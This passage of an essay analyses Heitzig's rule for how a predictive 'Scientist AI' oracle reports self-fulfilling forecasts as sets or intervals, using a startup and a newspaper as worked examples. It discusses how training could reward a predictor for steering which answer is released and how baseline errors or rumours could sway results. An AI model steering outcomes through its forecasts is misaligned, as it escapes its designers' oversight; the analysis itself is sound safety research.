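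The result is awkward to report, and it omits two of the three self-consistent figures, 0.80 and 0.90. The reactions start at 0.40 and move down towards 0.10, so they never exceed 0.80, above which they would move up towards 0.90. Heitzig therefore also considers an even-handed answer, the smallest qualifying set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single figure. Here, that set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

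His formulas also give the startup's chance of success after each answer. The smallest set has a midpoint of 0.25 and a width of 0.30, so after the founder and her investors hear it, the chance is 0.82 × 0.185 + 0.18 × 0.4, or about 0.22.

| Rule | What the system releases | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | No figure | 0.40 |
| Start from the baseline and update until consistent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
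| Commit to as little as possible (highest entropy) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Least harm, with the startup's failure as the harm | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heitzig's smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26, and points up to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Heitzig's even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

Each released answer is consistent by its own standard, but the startup's chance of success ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 across them. Heitzig's smallest set doesn't refer to any preference about the startup, but it still cuts the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.22. It would fail the Scientist AI's guardrail if the designers had specified the startup's failure as the harm, because the log-odds of failure rise by about 0.84, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5 used in earlier examples.

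### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Intervals are easier to read and compute, so Heitzig proposes allowing only them. He proves that the smallest interval has a simple form under two conditions:

- The reaction g to a single figure is continuous and never falls as the figure rises.
- The reaction to a set lies between the lowest and highest reactions to its individual figures.

The answer then goes from the baseline a to the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. That limit is the self-fulfilling forecast people would reach if they started with no forecast and kept asking for an updated one.

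The startup doesn't fully meet the second condition, and Heitzig blames this for the gaps in its smallest set. But he also shows that a reaction meeting both conditions can produce a set of isolated points if the oracle may report any set. Requiring the oracle to report an interval removes the gaps, because an interval includes everything between its ends. For the startup, the smallest interval is 0.10 to 0.40. It contains its own reactions because each one is an average of 0.4 and a figure between 0.10 and 0.31.

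If the interval ran from the baseline to the nearest stable self-consistent figure, it could leave out the figure that updating leads to. Suppose the baseline were 0.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. Announcing 0.6 would lower the chance to 0.54, outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, and later updates would take it to 0.1. Heitzig also objects that preferring the nearest figure brings back the discretion he is trying to remove.

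Intervals also make the search manageable. With two decimals, there are 101 possible values from 0 to 1, which form 5,151 intervals (counting single values) but about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Heitzig rounds the ends of each interval outwards so that the answer never looks more precise than the exact one.

### What the definition leaves open

Heitzig says his rule's only parameter is the family of sets the oracle may report. That family determines whether the startup's founder gets a broken set or a clean interval. He also regards the choice between the smallest and the even-handed set as a real modelling decision, and leaves open which standard is better.

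The baseline matters more. Suppose the founder's reaction to ranges met both of his conditions. The oracle would report 0.10 to 0.79 if the baseline were 0.79, and 0.81 to 0.90 if it were 0.81. Someone has to estimate what would happen if the oracle gave no figure, and an error of two percentage points could turn a pessimistic forecast into an optimistic one. An investor who knew the rule could try to push the baseline past 0.80 by spreading a few rumours. The baseline is also hard to define once people expect answers, because they may take the oracle's silence as bad news.

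It is already hard to estimate how people would react to a single figure that hasn't been reported before. With intervals, the oracle also has to predict how they would react to thousands of ranges, most of which nobody has published.

When only one figure is self-consistent, a set can be less useful than that figure. For the newspaper's fundraising appeal, where the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.7q, the self-consistent figure is 0.667. If the chance is 0.3 when the paper prints nothing, Heitzig's interval runs from 0.3 to 0.667. Readers who respond to its midpoint bring the chance to about 0.54. The interval contains 0.54 but is 37 percentage points wide, whereas a forecast of 0.667 would have been exactly right. A designer could reserve sets for cases where the search finds several consistent figures or none, but that would be one more rule to choose.

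### Does the rule remove the decision?

Heitzig presents his construction as a candidate for the Scientist AI's audited criteria, one that involves no discretion or agency. In his version, a network predicts the chance of the event after each hypothetical set, and a separate search finds the set to report. Developers can train the network with an ordinary proper scoring rule because it predicts only single probabilities. As long as no training signal passes back through the search, training does not reward the network for influencing which set is reported. To use this construction, the Scientist AI's designers would have to extend its scaffold, which releases one number or none, so that it can release sets.

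The rule also treats outcomes alike. If the founder asked for the chance of failure instead, each figure p in the answer would become 1 − p, but the smallest set would still describe the same prospects. Such a rule expresses no goal by the test of Fornasiere and colleagues.

The case against him is that people still chose the rule, and different rules lead to very different results. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that when systems adapt to one another, where they start determines which equilibrium they reach, and some equilibria may be far worse for society than others. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service whose routing looks best on the traffic it produces. The routing could be poor by other objectives, but data from those roads would keep confirming it.

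Both sides are right, but about different decisions. Suppose that by law the older candidate wins a tied election. The official who applies the law has nothing to decide, but the legislature did, and its choice benefits older candidates. Similarly, Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle nothing to decide when a query arrives, but the designers have already made a decision that affects every founder who asks. The rule also leaves more of the decision to the founder. If she hears "0.10 to 0.90", she still has to decide what to expect, and her expectation will help determine what happens.

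Moving the decision to the designers has advantages. They can work out what a rule would do in cases like the startup and compare it with other rules before anyone uses it, which is much harder with a tendency that a network has learned. Because the rule isn't learned, training can't gradually change it. If the rule does harm, the people who chose it can be identified and can change it. But designers can still choose a bad rule. For example, a company could openly instruct its scaffold to prefer whichever consistent forecast raises its own share price. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people from their safety argument.

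The rule also depends on numbers that the predictor supplies. Bengio and colleagues' argument that dangerous predictors are rare concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but near a tipping point one small error is enough. If the startup's true baseline is 0.81 and Q estimates it at 0.79, the scaffold will apply an audited rule correctly and still give the founder the wrong interval. Their guarantee excludes honest mistakes of this kind, so the designers would need to check how much an answer changes when the estimates behind it shift slightly, and withhold it if the change is large.

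Even with perfect estimates, a rule that starts from the baseline favours whatever people already expect, so a bank that depositors doubt may get a forecast that causes it to fail. A rule that selects the less harmful answer would save the bank, but only because the rule's designers had decided that the bank should survive.
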